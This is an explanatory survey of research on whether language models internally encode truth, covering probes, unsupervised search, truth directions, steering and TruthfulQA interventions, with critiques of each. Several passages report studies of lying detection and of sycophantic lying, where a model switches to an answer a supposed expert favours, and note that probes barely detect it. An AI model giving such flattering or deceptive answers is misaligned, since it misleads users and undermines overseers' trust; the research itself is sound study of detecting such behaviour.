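# Internal representations of truth and knowledge behind hallucination in language models

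## What would it mean for a model to know that it is wrong, and how can one look?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one short piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that reads as fact but is false or unsupported. For example, the model may name the wrong birthplace or credit a novel to the wrong author. It does so in the same tone as a correct answer, so a reader can't tell from the wording that it is wrong.

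Since about 2022, researchers have looked for signs of error in the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. If those numbers differ between true and false statements, a second program could read them and flag the false statements before anyone relies on them. Researchers still disagree about whether the numbers do differ, and whether any difference is related to truth.

### From text to numbers to the next word

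*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how a model continues the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in successive steps, called layers. Each layer computes a token's new list from its current list and those of the tokens before it. The numbers for a given token at a given layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (such as "Angels"), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

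A layer adds to the activations without overwriting them, so what an early layer writes can still be there many layers later. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the new activations as the sum of the old ones, the output of an attention step and the output of an MLP block. The attention step carries information between tokens, while the MLP works on each token separately and often retrieves facts.

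Information also moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. If the model computes anything like a judgment of whether the sentence is true, it should therefore appear at the end of the sentence, probably in a middle or late layer, after the model has processed grammar and word meaning.

### Two ways of getting a fact wrong

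Some hallucinations occur because the model never learned the fact, while others occur even though it did. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of three models into these two kinds. They asked each model every question six times, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as holding the fact if the right answer appeared all six times and as lacking it if the right answer never appeared, and they set aside the questions in between.

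Then they changed the prompts for questions that a model had always answered correctly. Some of the new prompts contained mistakes, and others only asked for factual and precise answers. Across these settings, the models got between 4% and 24% of the questions wrong. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual answers.

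The distinction between lacking knowledge and misapplying it matters because the remedies differ. If the model lacks a fact, the fact has to come from outside or the model should decline to answer, whereas a fact it holds might be recoverable from its activations. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual despite any flaws in the text, they repaired between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the model held, depending on the model and the setting, but never much more than 3% of the errors on facts it lacked. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 79.2% picked this distinction as the most critical one for describing hallucinations.

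It is hard to define what it means for a model to "hold" a fact. One sensible test is whether it answers correctly six times out of six, and another is whether it picks the right answer from a list. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, point out that reasonable tests disagree about which facts a model has available. They avoid the words "belief" and "knowledge" for their own measurements and say only whether a particular method can decode the answer from the activations. It helps to read other results in this field the same way.

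### What a signal could be tracking

If a model's activations differ between right and wrong answers, the difference could reflect truth. It could also reflect recall, meaning that the model used stored information about the subject, or plausibility, meaning that the text resembles what people write.

Truth, recall and plausibility usually go together, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples where they differ. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a guess that fits the grammar. For Barack Obama, a model may answer "Chicago" instead of Honolulu, because so much of its training text connects Obama with Chicago. Both completions are false and sound plausible, but only the second draws on something the model had learned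 about the person. A detector of truth would flag both sentences, a detector of recall would flag only the one about Johnston, and a detector of plausibility would flag neither.

Levinstein and Herrmann name more stand-ins for truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and contains no negation" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". On a set of short, uncontroversial, encyclopaedia-like sentences, each of these coincides with truth, so a detector of any one of them would classify every sentence correctly. Researchers largely have to use such sentences because they need examples whose truth nobody disputes.

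### Probes, directions and steering

The main tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. They run a few thousand labelled statements through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit the probe to the labels without changing the model. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

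A list of 4,096 activations can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the weights of a linear probe define a direction in that space. If true statements lie further along that direction than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. They can also find one by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

A probe that does well on the kind of statement it was trained on may have learned something peculiar to that kind, in which case it may not generalise to other kinds. Two common scores for probes are accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the chosen cut-off between "true" and "false". AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and it does not depend on a cut-off. An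 AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

A probe's high score shows only that the information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with artificial data that networks can pick up properties of their input incidentally, and that probes can recover a property well above chance even when it varies as random noise. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can forecast well by reversing his uncle's advice, but the resulting forecasts aren't the uncle's opinion, even though they depend entirely on him. Following work by Harding, they argue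 that a pattern of activations counts as a model's representation of truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it in its computation, and it can be wrong.

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. Researchers multiply the direction by some strength and add it to the activations while the model is running. If the output shifts from false answers to true ones, the activations along that direction have some influence on what the model writes. But Barez and colleagues caution that adding the direction may disturb several features of the computation at once, and that a direction which works on one task may do nothing on another.

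### The experiment of Azaria and Mitchell

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made this approach widely known with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some internal notion of truth just to predict text well. For example, a sensible continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" mentions an old misconception, while a continuation of "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss the other planets.

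To test this, they built a set of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, they took true statements from reference tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from a different row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, general science, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and removed 48 statements that at least one of two human checkers had questioned.

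They fed the statements to two 32-layer Meta models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and saved the activations at the end of each statement. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each topic held out in turn. Memorising which substances are gases, for example, would not help a probe tested on statements about cities.

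| Topic | Statements | Probe, OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Probe, Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Prompting OPT-6.7b with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 54.1% |
| Inventions | 876 | 72.7% | 89.4% | 48.0% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62.0% | 69.4% | 56.9% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 60.6% | 77.7% | 56.5% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81.2% | 86.6% | 55.4% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68.2% | 82.5% | 51.6% |
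| Average | | 71.0% | 83.0% | 53.7% |

The right-hand column shows few-shot prompting, in which the researchers put a few labelled statements into the prompt and compared the probabilities that OPT-6.7b gave to "true" and "false" for the next one. Even with examples from the topic being tested, this did little better than chance, and its accuracy never exceeded about 57% on any topic. A probe of the same design on the output of BERT, an older language model, averaged 54%, so a general summary of a sentence's meaning was not enough. Comparing a statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" worked better, reaching 69% on companies but averaging only 56%.

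Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers per model, and the averages of 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B come from whichever layer did best on the test. The other layers averaged 64% to 69% for OPT-6.7b and 71% to 81% for Llama 2 7B. They ran the prompting comparison only on OPT-6.7b, so Llama 2 7B has no prompting result to compare with its 83%. Both are small models from 2022 and 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how well one could read a current model, or how badly a current model would do if one simply asked it.

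To test whether a network of that size could fit any set of labels to the activations, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels at random and trained the probe again. Its accuracy on its training statements was 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones, so the activations do contain a regularity that correlates with the labels. The control doesn't show whether that regularity is truth or a property that often accompanies it, and Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes of this design fail on sentences as simple as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

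Some examples that Azaria and Mitchell chose as illustrations suggest that the probe measures more than how likely the model finds a sentence. OPT-6.7b gives "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, which is ordinary for a whole sentence, and the probe scores it at 0.99. Misspelling the name as "Duarnt" lowers the probability by a factor of nearly 200 billion, yet the probe score is still 0.71. "Kevin Durant is a baseball player" scores 0.0001. But "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which is true because "basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player, scores only 0.05. This one example proves nothing by itself, but it is what one would expect if unfamiliar wording can lower a score.

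### When the model writes the sentence itself

All these statements came from the researchers, but a hallucination is something the model writes. Azaria and Mitchell therefore gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write the next one, and kept 245 factual sentences, which three people checked against the web. Just under half were true. The probe, trained on all six topics, classified at best 63.6% of them correctly. It ranked the sentences better than it classified them, with an AUROC of 0.76, because it labelled about 70% of them true. Azaria and Mitchell wondered whether the probe accepts "any sentence that seems plausible". When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, of about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71.3%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, reached 84.4% on the 245 sentences when they asked it directly whether each was true. Later studies have tested models'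 own answers far more thoroughly.

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model can write a sentence that its own activations then mark as false mainly because it commits to one token at a time. "Pluto is the" leads to "smallest", since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but there are few true ways to finish the sentence after that word. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Probability can also be spread over so many true continuations that a single false one is more likely than any of them, and a model that picks tokens partly at random will sometimes pick a bad one. In each case, the activations could mark the sentence as false, if they do so at all, only once it is complete. This account is reasonable and fits the way models work, but the experiment does not test it.

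Despite the paper's title, Azaria and Mitchell's experiment doesn't test for lying either. Recent work on lie detection uses much stricter criteria. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) asks for test cases in which models verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Azaria and Mitchell's model mostly read sentences written by others. It wrote 245 itself, but nobody checked whether it could have supplied the right facts, so many of the false ones may be due to ignorance.

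Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for the pattern that the word "lying" suggests, in which a probe is confidently right while the model's answer is confidently wrong. In two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, this pattern was rare on two of three question sets and frequent only on the third, where the probe also made many mistakes of its own. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Liu and colleagues add that even a confident contradiction would not be enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

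## Do the probes detect truth, or something that usually goes with it?

Very few of Azaria and Mitchell's statements contain the word "not". A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements, since negating a statement just swaps true and false. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this by rebuilding the probes on LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model. The rebuilt probes did well on held-out topics, as the originals had, but five of the six did worse than chance on negated statements about science and companies.

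Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by training new probes on the plain versions of the same science statements, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did poorly on the negated science statements. They had learned something that matched truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones. One possibility is that they detected whether the things in a sentence belong together. Such a probe would accept both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", because both mention the same two things.

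This result could mean that models have no general truth signal, or that they have one and the training method missed it.

### A search without labels

A probe trained on human labels can at best learn what the labellers know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

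It works in four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Run both through the model and save the activations at the last token.
2. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
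3. Use a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible on average:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the confidence loss discourages this. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has losses of 0 and 0.25, so training favours the first probe. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.9 and 0.8, and picks "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

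Neither loss depends on which answers are correct. A probe that swaps the two probabilities for every question has the same loss and gives the opposite answers. Burns and colleagues scored whichever of the two versions was more accurate, so CCS cannot score below 50%.

The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and completing stories. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten sets. Over the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers reached 67.2%, after the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that the model chose each answer half the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of what the activations contained. On GPT-J, the only model built like a current chatbot, CCS reached 61.7%.

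Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with questions answered wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than UnifiedQA giving wrong answers despite representing the right ones, because a footnote in the paper reports that an opening with correct answers had a similar effect. CCS was also robust only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, which generates the answer.

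### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the two losses are not specific to knowledge. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both losses are zero, the lowest possible value, even if the property has nothing to do with the answer.

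The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the text. In one experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels dropped to 50% on the reviews. Many of the CCS runs instead sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

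More realistic distractions also misled the methods. When the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, the methods recovered Alice's opinion. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS runs then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, though they did well on other topics. The runs differed only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the film-review test, the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not anyone's opinion.

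CCS also gave much the same answers as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most and doesn't use the logic of yes and no. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' own results, in which their PCA variant averaged 70.1%. Most of the performance seems to come from pairing the texts, with the losses adding little. Levinstein and Herrmann found the clearest failure when they tested linear CCS probes on plain sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but an accuracy of only 53% to 56%.

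All this counts against searching for truth without labels, but it doesn't show that the activations don't represent truth. In the banana experiment, plots showed that the activations still grouped by the reviews' actual sentiment, though more weakly, and probes trained with labels worked well throughout.

### Better data and a simpler probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements, chosen to separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. They used fixed templates to write sets of simple statements on topics such as the locations of cities ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. For each set, they made an opposite set by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They also joined city statements with "and" and "or", and took more varied statements from earlier studies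 for testing. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find out where to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran a prompt with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved the model's activations. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago", which made the statement false, and swapped in the saved activations one at a time, measuring how far each swap moved the model's verdict from FALSE to TRUE. Swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its verdict. They chose to probe the activations at the end of the statement because these could hold a summary of the whole sentence.

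Their preferred probe needs no training, only the difference between the average activations of true statements (μ⁺) and false ones (μ⁻):

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activation of a new statement minus the average activation of its set, and σ maps its position along the truth direction θ to a value between 0 and 1. The usual alternative, logistic regression, fits the boundary that best separates the training examples. If some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the overlap. This may improve classification, but the tilted direction is no longer the one along which truth varies.

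The larger models had more general directions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false comparisons separated clearly, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". The two kinds of comparison shared a direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. For the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although number comparisons and translations have almost nothing in common. Probes generally transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites. For instance, association correlates positively with truth in plain statements about cities and negatively in negated ones, so its effect largely cancels out when a probe is trained on both.

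To test plausibility separately, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts to tell whether each ended in the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where the correlation between a sentence's probability and its truth is 0.95. They did worse than chance on some sets where the correlation is negative. It is −0.89 in the negated translations, for example, because the most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". The truth probes must therefore have used something besides plausibility.

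### Pushing a statement from false to true

Marks and Tegmark then steered the models. They showed each model two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. At the end of the third, they added θ to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled θ so that adding it once would move the average false statement to the average true one. An effect of 0 means the label didn't change. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths, or the reverse.

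| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
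| Cities and negated cities | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference-of-means probes trained on cities and negated cities had intervention effects of .85 and .97, compared with .33 and .52 for logistic regression, although both types of probe classify the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap is much smaller, and logistic regression is slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

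The "likely text" direction is a bad detector of truth, yet steering with it moved the 13-billion-parameter model by .70 and .54. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it was more effective than the direction from plain cities at making the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability nearly coincide on the translations they steered, but they leave the question open. If they are right, the steering test is weaker evidence for truth over plausibility than the classification tests, since it used only those translations. The steering test also used only sentences written by the researchers, not the model's own.

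Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Including negated statements doesn't help, because a statement like "Paris is not in Australia" is also both true and commonly believed.

Training a model to predict text could produce a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then, over a much longer period, developed a direction separating true from false. This direction improved its predictions because a false statement made further false ones more likely. They report a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. However,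 a direction learned this way would reflect how reliable a text is, which helps prediction only to the extent that the training text corresponds to the truth.

### Where in the model negation works

Whether probes fail on negated statements depends largely on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on other plain statements about cities. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones (AUROC of about 0). Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

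Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. The general direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated, while the polarity direction reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounts for more. A probe from an early layer may therefore pick up association before the model has processed how "not" changes the sentence's meaning.

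This accounts for some failures but perhaps not for Levinstein and Herrmann's, since they probed relatively late layers. Their model was also older, and their sentences were more varied. Recent results from training on both plain and negated statements are much better. *Social Priors*, a 2026 paper on how language models trust and cooperate, fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B using such statements about cities and translations. On new statements, it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 in each of 15 models, and it responded correctly to negation. But at a cut-off that allowed 1% false positives, it detected only half of the positive cases in the median model.

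Probes still have trouble with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these claims scored 0.82, so the activations contain some information about whether the claims are true. But a probe trained on a two-city version, which a model can solve without really counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city one. Probes failed in a similar way on sums with two or three operations. The harder claims are also longer, which could partly explain the failures. The largest model tested had only about 9 billion parameters.

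### One direction or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and narrow truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

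The probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In another set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. On both sets the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

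A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. After removing the general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that worked on one kind of statement and hardly at all on the rest. The general direction is closer to whether the model is being honest in the situation. It can't be a direction of literal truth, because one of the sets labels true sentences as lies. Finding it took labelled examples of each situation, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

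The angle between two probes' directions can also be a poor guide to how well the probes transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and gives this as the reason probes don't transfer. Ying and colleagues point out that the activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100. When they gave those dimensions more weight, the similarity between two probes' directions explained 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle.

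Training a model to be a chatbot seems to push sycophancy further from the other kinds of statement. Probes trained on those other kinds reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

Steering worked better with the narrow directions than with the general one. On 1,024 factual questions put to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the narrow directions made the correct answer more likely relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average. The general direction made it about 7% less likely. Both effects were small, and they were smallest on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which is where a correction would matter most.

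### Statements that are neither true nor false

Almost all these probes can only classify a statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned anything about Staakess, so a probe should classify the sentence as neither. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified such sentences as one or the other, even when they were given a way to abstain. A probe trained on all three classes did much better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so a low truth score does not necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

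In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained such probes after relabelling one group of "neither" statements as true, to see how far the boundary moved. Relabelling invented statements changed up to 40.6% of the verdicts, with the largest change in a set about word meanings. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as those about Gotham City, changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than wording. However, the invented statements outnumbered the fictional ones in every set, and their spelling patterns were closer to those of the true statements. Either difference could have moved the boundary further, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

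## When a model answers wrongly, does it hold the right answer inside?

Researchers wrote most of the statements in those experiments, which leaves open what happens when a model writes a wrong answer of its own. Its activations might favour the right answer, or they might only mark the given one as wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues point out in *Inside-Out* (2025) that a probe may flag wrong answers just by detecting the model's uncertainty.

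### The gap between recognising and answering

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compared how well a probe identifies true answers with how often the model, Meta's small LLaMA-7B, writes them. The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. When *TruthfulQA* came out, the best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

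Each question comes with several true and false reference answers, which gave Li and colleagues 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model and trained a separate probe on every attention head. An attention step has many heads working in parallel, each carrying its own information from earlier tokens to the current one. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one, on the 18th head of layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

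Li and colleagues put the gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers at about 40 points. The gap appears even larger in their tables, where the probe scores 83.3% and LLaMA-7B writes truthful answers only 31.6% of the time. But the two figures come from different tasks. The probe classifies reference answers as true or false, and there are about 4.1 false ones per question and 3.2 true ones, so a probe that called every answer false would score 56%. A model that has to write its answer has no such baseline. The 83.3% is also the best score among all the attention heads, measured on the same question-answer pairs that Li and colleagues used to rank them. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the model held the right answer to another 40% of the questions.

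A probe can also outperform the model's answers for more ordinary reasons. Liu and colleagues rarely found the probe and the model confidently contradicting each other, and they traced much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. When their probe gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, while the model's own probabilities were often far off. Unlike the model, the probe had also been trained on labelled examples. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it did better than the probe on two of three question sets. The probe and the model were also confident on different questions, and combining them raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the model alone.

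### Shifting activations while the model writes

Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. Their method, inference-time intervention, has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones.
2. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out pairs and keep the top K.
3. For each of these heads, compute the difference-of-means truth direction and the standard deviation of the activations along it.
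4. While the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head by α standard deviations along its direction, and repeat this for every token.

In symbols, the attention step of a layer becomes:

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕx) + α σₕ θₕ)

Here x is a token's activations before the attention step and x′ is its activations afterwards. For each head h, Pₕ converts x into a shorter list of numbers, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ converts the result back to full length. The method adds only the term α σₕ θₕ, where θₕ is the truth direction and σₕ is the standard deviation along it. For heads outside the top K, θₕ is zero. The shift is the same for any text, so one can build it into the model with almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after trying a range of values.

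The table shows their main results. For the LLaMA-7B rows, they used 5% of the questions to find the directions or to supply examples for the prompt. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots that other groups built from LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found the directions on half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Model and method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
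|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, both | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

The abstract describes Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness, but these figures are a truth score multiplied by an informativeness score. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truth score by never answering. Alpaca's gain did not come from avoiding questions, since nearly all its answers stayed informative. Vicuna's informative share fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score. With larger values of α, LLaMA-7B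 answered "I have no comment" more often.

Putting a few example answers in the prompt worked at least as well for LLaMA-7B as changing its activations. Changing the activations also had little effect on how often the model gave the true option the highest probability in multiple-choice questions. If this method mainly brought out right answers that the model already held, we would expect that rate to rise more.

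Li and colleagues also tried the TruthfulQA directions on other multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (57 academic subjects). These gains are much smaller than Alpaca's. Ying and colleagues' later steering of a newer Llama model also had small effects on factual questions. All three models date from 2023, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

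TruthfulQA is easy to game. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* explained that many of the wrong options paraphrase one another, so a model shown all of them can often pick the odd one out, and introduced a new version to fix this. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the two-choice version, found that a classifier can separate true answers from false ones using six surface features, including negation, hedging and length.

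Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of separate answers, so the odd-one-out trick doesn't explain their multiple-choice scores. But their probes learned from the benchmark's reference answers. Part of the 83.3% probe accuracy could come from detecting negation and hedging, and steering along a direction that tracks these would favour cautious answers, which TruthfulQA tends to reward. The experiments don't measure how large that part is.

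### Right answers that the model rarely writes

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on answers that models had written. They found the clearest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Columbia" in a long reply about the capital of South Carolina. A probe that reads only the end of the reply can miss much of this signal.

The probes transferred poorly between ten datasets. Some appeared to work on a new task, but little of this transfer remained after Orgad and colleagues subtracted the performance achievable from the model's output probabilities alone. This makes a universal signal of error unlikely, at least in the form their probes could find.

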